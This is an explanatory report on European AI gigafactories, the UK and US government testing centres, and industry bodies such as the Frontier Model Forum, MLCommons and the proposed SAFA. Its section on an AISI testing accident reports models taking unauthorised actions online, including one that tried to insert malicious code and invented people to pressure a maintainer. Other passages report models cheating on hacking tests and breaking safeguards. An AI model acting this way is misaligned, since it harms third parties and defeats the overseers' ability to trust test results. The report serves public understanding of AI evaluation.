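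The process has been slow. EuroHPC JU planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later, and did so on July 30. It wanted the bids by November 12, but its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives December 3 as the deadline for large sites and February 4, 2027 for medium ones. EuroHPC JU extended the second deadline because some governments had not finished approving their budgets. Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to open their sites, so the first gigafactories may not open until the second half of 2028.

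One bidding group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, wants to build an AI gigafactory in the Nordic and Baltic countries (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

### Who pays for a gigafactory

EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Suppose a large one costs €5 billion, of which €4 billion pays for chips and other computing equipment. (The split is invented.) The tender limits the EU's payments to 17 percent of the equipment cost, which is €680 million here, and the participating countries must at least match them. If they match them exactly, the public money comes to at most €1.36 billion:

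| Payer | First phase | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | up to €480 million |
| Participating countries | €200 million | up to €480 million |
| Total | €400 million | up to €960 million |

Officially, the EU can contribute up to €1 billion to a large site, but the site would need almost €5.9 billion of computing equipment to qualify for the full amount.

Governments pay nothing until the site is working, then pay in instalments over five years in exchange for computing time. The companies therefore have to raise the whole €5 billion themselves. After the government payments, they still have to recover at least €3.64 billion from other customers, plus the cost of electricity, staff and loans.

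Only the €400 million is certain when the companies sign. The money for expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, but the companies don't have to expand until it is available. Across all seven sites, the EU has about €1 billion now and hopes for €4 billion later. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this €1 billion with the €30 billion that officials expect the programme to attract in total.

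In return, governments get computing time at a price agreed in advance, with a large discount expected under the tender. If an hour on an H100 cost €2, the first €400 million would buy 200 million hours, enough to run about 4,600 chips continuously for five years. That is a little over a tenth of the site's initial minimum and fewer chips than Isambard-AI has. The actual amount may be smaller because the money would also cover software and support requested in the tender. If a government wants a large block of chips to train a big model, the operator only has to make its "best efforts" to provide one.

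The contract gives governments some control over the site but no ownership. The Commission and the countries that buy computing time form an oversight body, which must approve major changes in the site's ownership or purpose and can block foreign customers that raise security concerns. EuroHPC owns the supercomputers it buys for AI factories, but at a gigafactory the EU is mainly a customer. Being a customer saves public money if a project never opens, but the companies keep the chips' remaining value when the contract ends.

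### Is there enough demand?

When the European Commission asked in 2025 who might build a gigafactory, it received 76 replies proposing 60 sites in 16 countries. The Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) presented this as a clear success, but the replies were non-binding and came from organisations that wanted to build data centres rather than from customers who would rent them.

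Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by a digital policy think tank, questions where the gigafactories' customers will come from. Bidders have to show that they have customers, for example with letters of intent, but these don't have to be European. The tender allows "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies, to rent capacity and resell it under their own rules. Open Future thinks gigafactories will probably need such customers to cover their costs. The gigafactories would then depend on the companies whose dominance they are supposed to reduce.

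The tender tries to limit this danger. A site that starts with a few big customers must have a plan, with dates, for attracting more European ones, and the security checks also apply to the hyperscalers' users. But a plan doesn't guarantee demand, and an operator with unused capacity and a large loan will find it hard to turn away a customer like Microsoft.

Open Future also objects that the EU is committing itself to one kind of AI, very large models. If European companies turn out to want small models that run on modest hardware, the EU will have spent its money on the wrong machines. Building ahead of demand may also push companies towards very large models because the subsidised sites are suited to them.

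The financing gives some protection against building capacity that too few customers want, because private investors would lose most of the money and so have a strong reason to check demand first. They have no similar reason to care whether the customers are European. If enough Europeans wanted to rent this capacity at full price, companies could presumably build it without public help, as they did with the £44 billion of data centres in Britain. The EU's spending is easier to justify if it pays for things the market might not supply, such as European control and cheaper access for researchers.

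### The case against foreign clouds

The tender requires a gigafactory's core operations to stay under EU jurisdiction and its lead organisation to be under European control, partly for legal reasons. A foreign government can use its own laws to demand data from a cloud company based in its territory, even if the data is in Europe. Without these requirements, companies and public bodies with sensitive data may refuse to use the site.

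The other concern is that a foreign supplier could withdraw its service, raise its prices or favour customers at home. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories so that European businesses do not depend solely on providers from outside the EU. Its members would benefit from subsidised computing power, but that doesn't make the concern unreasonable. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity", according to Quartz (2026).

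Gigafactories will still run mostly on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. In June 2026 EuroHPC told potential bidders that anyone using American chips would have to follow American restrictions on them. This is hard to reconcile with the tender's requirement that sites be immune to interference from foreign law.

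Gigafactories would nevertheless reduce the risk of Europe suddenly losing access to AI compute. A foreign cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, but chips already installed in Europe would keep working even if the manufacturer stopped selling new ones. Europe would then have a few years to find replacements before the old chips became obsolete.

### National money for national sites

A government's pledge to a gigafactory generally applies only to a site on its own territory, and lapses if EuroHPC chooses no site there. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time jointly. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That is the minimum needed to match the EU's first payment to one medium site.

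This rule makes it easier for a finance minister to defend the spending, but it gives governments a reason to compete for sites and little reason to pay for a better site in a neighboring country. A country with cheap electricity and a small budget may lose to one with expensive electricity and a large budget. EuroHPC expects the seven sites to be in at least seven countries. Two options reduce the competition but don't end it. Bidders can propose one project across several countries, with the EU dividing its payments according to where the chips are. Countries without a site can also buy computing time.

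In a 2024 report, the European Court of Auditors found that the EU had coordinated its AI measures poorly with those of its member states and had not monitored investment systematically. The auditors' figures on EuroHPC measure what companies contribute, not how many of them use the machines. The court has put investments in AI and supercomputing on its programme for 2026 and 2027, so a better test of the AI factories may follow.

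### No reserved share for safety testing

The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the EU's rules for the most capable AI models and can evaluate them itself. The gigafactory tender divides public computing time by type of service and reserves none for the AI Office or for safety testing. At a large site, 60 percent initially goes to computing power and tools for building models, and 40 percent to ready-made AI services. These services can include safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act, but those help customers with their own systems and are not independent tests of frontier models.

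The Commission could still give the AI Office some of the computing time it buys, since EuroHPC told bidders that public buyers would be free to allocate their time. A reserved share would matter most for testing models whose weights anyone can download, because the tester has to supply the chips. To test a model that a company keeps on its own computers, the AI Office needs its own legal powers or the company's cooperation more than a gigafactory.

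### A CERN for AI

Some researchers want Europe to pool far more resources. Their model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. CERN's member states pay according to national income and share machines that few could afford alone. CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned for a "CERN for AI", a large public laboratory with its own scientists as well as computers.

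The gigafactories have little in common with CERN, although the Commission compared them to it when it announced them in 2025. Companies will own the gigafactories, which will be spread across the continent, and most national contributions will depend on where the sites are.

Supporters of a central laboratory argue that Europe wastes money by dividing it among many sites, each too small to compete. The EU and its member states may spend up to €10 billion on computing time at seven gigafactories. The same sum would buy two publicly owned gigafactories, not counting running costs. A central laboratory could also offer leading scientists an alternative to American companies, and study the safety of advanced models without pressure to sell them.

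Critics doubt that CERN is a good model for AI. Physicists who need a giant collider have nowhere else to go, while AI researchers can join companies that pay better and have more chips. A collider stays useful for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so member states would have to keep agreeing on large new payments. Such partnerships can also move slowly, as with the fusion project ITER, which is still under construction after repeated delays. CERN's founding treaty also requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. A laboratory that built frontier models might have to keep some results secret, and its members would have to agree on who could see them.

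A laboratory that only studied safety would avoid some of these problems because it could test models that others had built. It would need fewer chips and would not have to keep up with the companies. But its members would still have to pay for a laboratory that most of them would not host, which the gigafactory pledges suggest governments are reluctant to do.

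## Government testing centres in the United States and Britain

The British and American governments each run a centre that tests frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of DSIT, the science and technology department. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the US Commerce Department. The centres need a company's permission to test a model before its release. Most leading American companies have agreed to such tests, but in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly keeping new models from AISI.

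### What a testing centre needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send the model questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also get some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine all of the model's internals and retrain it.

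The difference matters most when a model refuses a dangerous request. The model may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but have been trained to refuse. In the second case, somebody may find a way around the refusal. Testers can tell these two cases apart more easily if the company gives them a version of the model without safeguards.

Testers also need time and information about how the company trained and protected the model. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to run existing automated tests, but it leaves little time to write new ones or find out why a result looks odd.

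The British government has promised AISI priority access to its AI supercomputers, but long tests are expensive even if a company runs the model on its own chips. One attempt at an AISI hacking simulation can use 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, ten full-length attempts would cost $5,000 for one model on one test. Setting a lower token limit to save money can make a model seem less capable than it is, because AISI has found that models do better when testers raise the limit.

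The specialists include hackers, biologists, chemists and people who understand how language models work. They need computers that a model cannot use to reach the outside world, and for some tests they need rooms and networks cleared for state secrets. A company can pay for most of this, but it cannot buy classified knowledge. UK AISI gives this as a reason for governments to do some of the testing themselves.

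### One test from start to finish

In July 2026 the two centres jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was already in use, but Moonshot had not yet let people download its weights, a step that a company can't reverse.

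1. The testers got access to the model, which Moonshot had released on July 16. American companies often send the centres a version with weaker safeguards or none. Kimi K3 kept its own safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting attacks. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the centres could run.
2. They chose two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Breaking into all of it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert.
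3. They ran the tests. Kimi K3 made ten attempts at the simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens for each.
4. They compared the results with those of other models, including American ones with their safeguards switched off. To combine different tests, they put the models on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time.
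5. They published a report on July 23, a week after the model came out and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They updated it in August.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
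| Complete break-ins (of 10 attempts) | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model for hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent and reached only step 11 in the network on average.

The centres concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts, and it also puts Kimi K3 well behind the American models.

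### An accident during testing

A few days later, AISI discovered that models it was testing had targeted real people. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

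In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance was almost all that had prevented it.

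AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch tests as they ran. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports on October 1 that the institute could resume most testing.

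AISI deserves credit for publishing all this, since a private tester that depended on the companies for income might not have done so. But the accident gives companies a legitimate reason to hesitate before handing over a model without safeguards.

### CAISSI and its agreements

The Biden administration founded the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its 2026 name includes "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

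According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre (CAISSI) makes voluntary agreements with AI companies, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This duty is in tension with its testing work, because a poor test result for an American model would strengthen the case for such regulation.

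OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. An official presentation, NIST (2026), summarises what such agreements provide:

- access to models before and after release;
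- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that testers may try to break the safeguards;
- confidential sharing of the results, which the company can use to improve its safeguards.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That is a respectable number for a small office, but it may include tests done after release, and it doesn't show how thorough the tests were.

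CAISI gets much of its specialist knowledge from other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Their experts can join CAISI's tests, and the agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings.

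The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for compute. NHTSA spent more than that, adjusted for inflation, on rating cars in 2004. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may be acting in the public interest, but it also uses the centre's services and so benefits when taxpayers fund them.

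### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or support cyberattacks.
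2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

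The order says the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A draft had allowed up to 90 days for review, but companies objected that taking that long would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Thirty days would be much longer than the week AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the order says "up to 30 days", so a company that offers three would still comply. The classified test covers only cyberattacks, whereas CAISI also examines biological and chemical dangers. The order does not name CAISI. It asks for the Commerce Department's advice on designing the system but does not require the NSA's director to consult the department about individual models.

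The officials had 60 days to design the system. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft that the White House had no plans to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

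Some secrecy makes sense, because published test questions would lose their value and could show an enemy what the government fears most. But those reasons don't apply to the review procedure, because the government could publish how long a review lasts, who does it and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from AI companies, should assess the models first. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

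Companies have reasons to cooperate that the order doesn't mention. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on their security before letting them return. The order's ban on licensing applies only to the order itself and doesn't limit the government's other legal powers. After what happened in June, companies may therefore feel some pressure to take part in the voluntary review. Forlini reports that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a model built for cybersecurity.

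### Who runs CAISSI?

In April 2026 CAISSI's director lost his job within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and that CAISSI's leaders should be closer to the people who make decisions about AI.

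The Associated Press reported on November 8, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It issued a statement about the president's new "Super Intelligence Force", America's continued leadership and a report he had commissioned on AI risks.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress results that embarrass AI companies. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. CAISI has always answered to a cabinet member, so it was never as independent as a court. But NIST has a reputation for careful measurement to protect, while the president's staff have more immediate political concerns.

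The public would have difficulty noticing any interference. CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments of how safe particular models are, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The assessments it published earlier in 2026 included those of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISSI offers confidentiality to companies that cooperate with it, so Americans could read more about Chinese models than about the ones they mostly use.

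### Britain's AISI

AISI has more money than the US centre, roughly $80 million a year, and publishes much more. The difference in budgets exaggerates the difference in testing, because AISI also does a lot of other research and gives grants. Its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, has raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects. AISI also hired scarce specialists unusually fast for a government body. When its first chair arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI.

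The British government has agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. Microsoft joined them in May 2026, on the same day it signed with CAISI, the American centre. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of a ministry, as CAISI is.

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises most of its findings, and several concern the pace of change or the reliability of tests:

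- The length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.
- The best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking in mid-2026. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.
- Models cheated in every one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, so a high score does not always mean that the model did the task as intended.
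- In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models.

The institute has also shown that safeguards can be broken. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave. Every model's safeguards failed at least once. The testers recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts, and a determined attacker can easily make 29 attempts. Raconteur does not identify the models, so readers cannot use the results to choose a safer one.

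### Inspect

AISI's most widely shared product is Inspect, a free program for testing language models that it released in 2024. A tester writes a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Inspect sends the tasks to a model, lets the model use tools such as a command line if the test requires it, and records and scores the results. It can also use a second model to do the scoring. Since releasing Inspect, AISI has published dozens of ready-made tests, tools for isolating models during tests, and some of the software it uses in its own research.

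METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has replaced its own testing software with Inspect, and the research group Epoch AI uses Inspect for benchmarks. METR's switch is stronger evidence of Inspect's quality, because METR already had working software. Inspect is close to a pure public good. A private company could have written it, but would have had little reason to give it away and maintain it for competitors.

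### The international network

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Later that year they published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A wider group of government institutes met for the first time in November 2024, in San Francisco. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

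The network mostly works on common testing methods, which are useful because countries can't compare results if they test differently. In 2025 its members jointly tried out tests of AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. They have since published a list of agreed practices and open questions, and they met again in Seoul in July 2026. The network does not give its members access to anyone's models, so each institute has to negotiate its own access.

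### What companies can still withhold

A company can withhold the whole model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. AISI had put its riskiest hacking tests on hold because of the July accident, and the pause may have contributed to the refusals. Some cooperation continued. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra three days after the article, and in October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. But AISI's main purpose is to find dangers before release, and it apparently could not do that for the withheld models.

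Companies that do cooperate can still limit what testers see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could check AI companies, finds that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. It cites the two government centres as examples of deeper access. Even so, the deeper access it knows of was limited to:

- sending questions to the model over a connection to the company's computers;
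- versions of the model that don't refuse requests;
- the model's written reasoning;
- some unpublished documents;
- one interview with a member of staff;
- private assurances from the company on specific points.

Nobody outside the companies got the model weights. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could safely give outsiders more access by taking the same precautions that other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They add that companies often accept outside tests that no law requires, so the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that gains from a week of black-box testing could still lose from a month of white-box testing, especially if a competitor releases its own model in the meantime.

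Voluntary access has nevertheless achieved more than a sceptic might have expected in 2023. The centres have tested unreleased models with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with the American centre found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such results benefit the company, which gets free expert help, and its customers, who get a safer product.

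Voluntary access is less reliable when a test could delay a launch or damage a company's reputation. A centre that needs a company's permission for its next test also has a reason to report gently on the last one. There is little sign that AISI has done so, given how openly it described what Mythos 5 did, but a month later Anthropic was turning AISI down.

The American government has other ways to put pressure on a company, as the export controls showed, but Britain has few ways to influence companies based in California. Parliament could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain. Companies might then release their models later there than elsewhere, in which case any dangers could emerge in other countries before British users had access.

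## What AI companies have built together without the state

AI companies have jointly produced research reports, a safety benchmark and some software, and have set up a small grant fund. They have not built a shared laboratory for testing frontier models, although in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint body that might run tests.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies had promised to make sure their AI products were safe before releasing them. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the promises involved outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a member-funded non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders must have started planning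 the Forum before the announcement, but they were negotiating with the White House at the time, so government pressure probably contributed to its creation.

When it launched, the Forum promised a public library of evaluations and benchmarks for frontier models. It seems never to have built one, and has mostly published reports on how to assess and manage dangerous capabilities. The closest equivalent is the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, which the British government's AISI provides for free.

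In 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to share confidential information about threats, worrying new capabilities and weaknesses in their models. A company that finds a new way around its own safeguards can warn the others before attackers try it on them. Nuclear utilities have a similar exchange through INPO, whose inspectors check that plants act on the warnings. The Forum has no such inspectors, and outsiders can't tell how much its members share.

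The Forum's founders started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They put in a little over $10 million for grants to independent researchers, mainly to develop new evaluations. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025. The Forum then took over, so researchers now apply for grants to an organisation that depends on the companies whose models they study.

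The fund is small compared with what companies in other industries have committed to joint projects. SEMATECH's members together paid about $100 million a year in the late 1980s, and four oil companies promised $1 billion for containment equipment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, about 3,000 times the fund's initial size. Outside testers also lack access to unreleased models, which a grant doesn't give them.

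### MLCommons and a benchmark with secret questions

MLCommons comes closer to a shared testing facility. It is a non-profit with more than 125 members, including chip makers, AI companies and universities. It grew out of a benchmark for how fast computers train AI models. Chip makers supported that benchmark because their customers wanted to compare speeds.

In April 2024 MLCommons published a trial version of a safety benchmark for chatbots. It replaced that version in December with a fuller one called AILuminate, which works like this:

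1. MLCommons collected 24,000 prompts that invite a harmful answer in one of 12 categories, such as violent crime, suicide or hate. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret.
2. The chatbot answers the secret prompts.
3. A group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.
4. MLCommons grades the chatbot by comparing its share of bad answers with that of a reference system based on openly available models.

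As a made-up example, suppose the reference system gives bad answers to 1 percent of the 12,000 secret prompts, or 120. A chatbot with 60 to 180 bad answers is rated "good", one with fewer than 60 "very good", and one with more than 360 "poor". Only "excellent" has a fixed standard, fewer than one bad answer in a thousand, or fewer than 12 here. A "good" chatbot is therefore about as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough.

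MLCommons keeps half of its test secret, which prevents companies from simply training their models on it. It has published grades for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so businesses choosing a chatbot can compare them on the same questions. In October 2025 it added a trial test of how models respond when users try to trick them into misbehaving, and the models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

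No regulator ordered this work, though a foundation set up by Singapore's government helped with it. MLCommons is still the best example in AI of companies building a shared test because they had a use for it. It resembles the earlier $40 million case, in which the firms together gain enough to pay for the facility themselves. However, AILuminate mostly measures whether a chatbot gives bad answers to ordinary users. It does not test whether a model can break into a company's network, which takes the longer and more expensive tests that the British and American government centres run.

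### Nvidia's platform for AI agents

The newest joint product is shared software led by a single supplier. On September 28, 2026, Daws (2026) reported in *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* that NVIDIA was launching a platform with two main parts. One is runtime sandboxing, which confines a running agent to a closed environment where it can reach only the files and systems it needs. The other is monitoring built into the hardware, which may be harder for an agent to switch off if it has taken over the software around it.

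Olson's theory explains fairly well why Nvidia would take the lead. If businesses are afraid to run agents, they need fewer chips, so Nvidia can profit from safety software that it gives away. It does not have to wait for its partners to agree on how to share the cost. But one company's commercial interests could then shape a tool that everybody relies on. For example, the monitoring might work best on Nvidia's own chips.

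It is too early to know how many companies will use the platform, and a long list of partners is weak evidence that many will. The platform can limit the damage a badly behaved agent does, but unlike a testing centre, it doesn't assess how dangerous the underlying model is.

### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury's plan

By the summer of 2026, some leading AI companies wanted a regulator, or at least more predictable regulation. In June the government had put export controls on Anthropic's two best models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

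On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. A board of independent technical experts would review the models under federal oversight, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests for cyberattacks and biological threats.

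Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money. He wrote that funding would have to be "substantial" to attract top talent and pay for large-scale testing (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the plan. Altman and Musk rarely agree, so their shared support was more significant than most endorsements.

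The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and by July 20 the president's chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Claims Journal describes it as an attempt to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking as well as AI companies tired of improvised decisions. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, how it would assess models, or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice in one respect, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

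The idea then stalled when a White House draft of an executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

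### What SAFA would do

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

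According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, had too few resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to add more. The centre's small budget supports their view. But the group had not settled how SAFA and the centre would divide the work, and testing the same models for the same dangers twice would waste scarce specialists' time. SAFA would also depend on the government for anything that requires classified knowledge.

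Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models pass a capability threshold that SAFA itself would set. Membership rules were still open in late September, and Stan notes that nobody had set out how SAFA would enforce its standards. FINRA can expel a broker from the business because federal law makes membership compulsory, whereas a company expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

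The group had thought about credibility, and its possible leaders included former officials from both parties, such as Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

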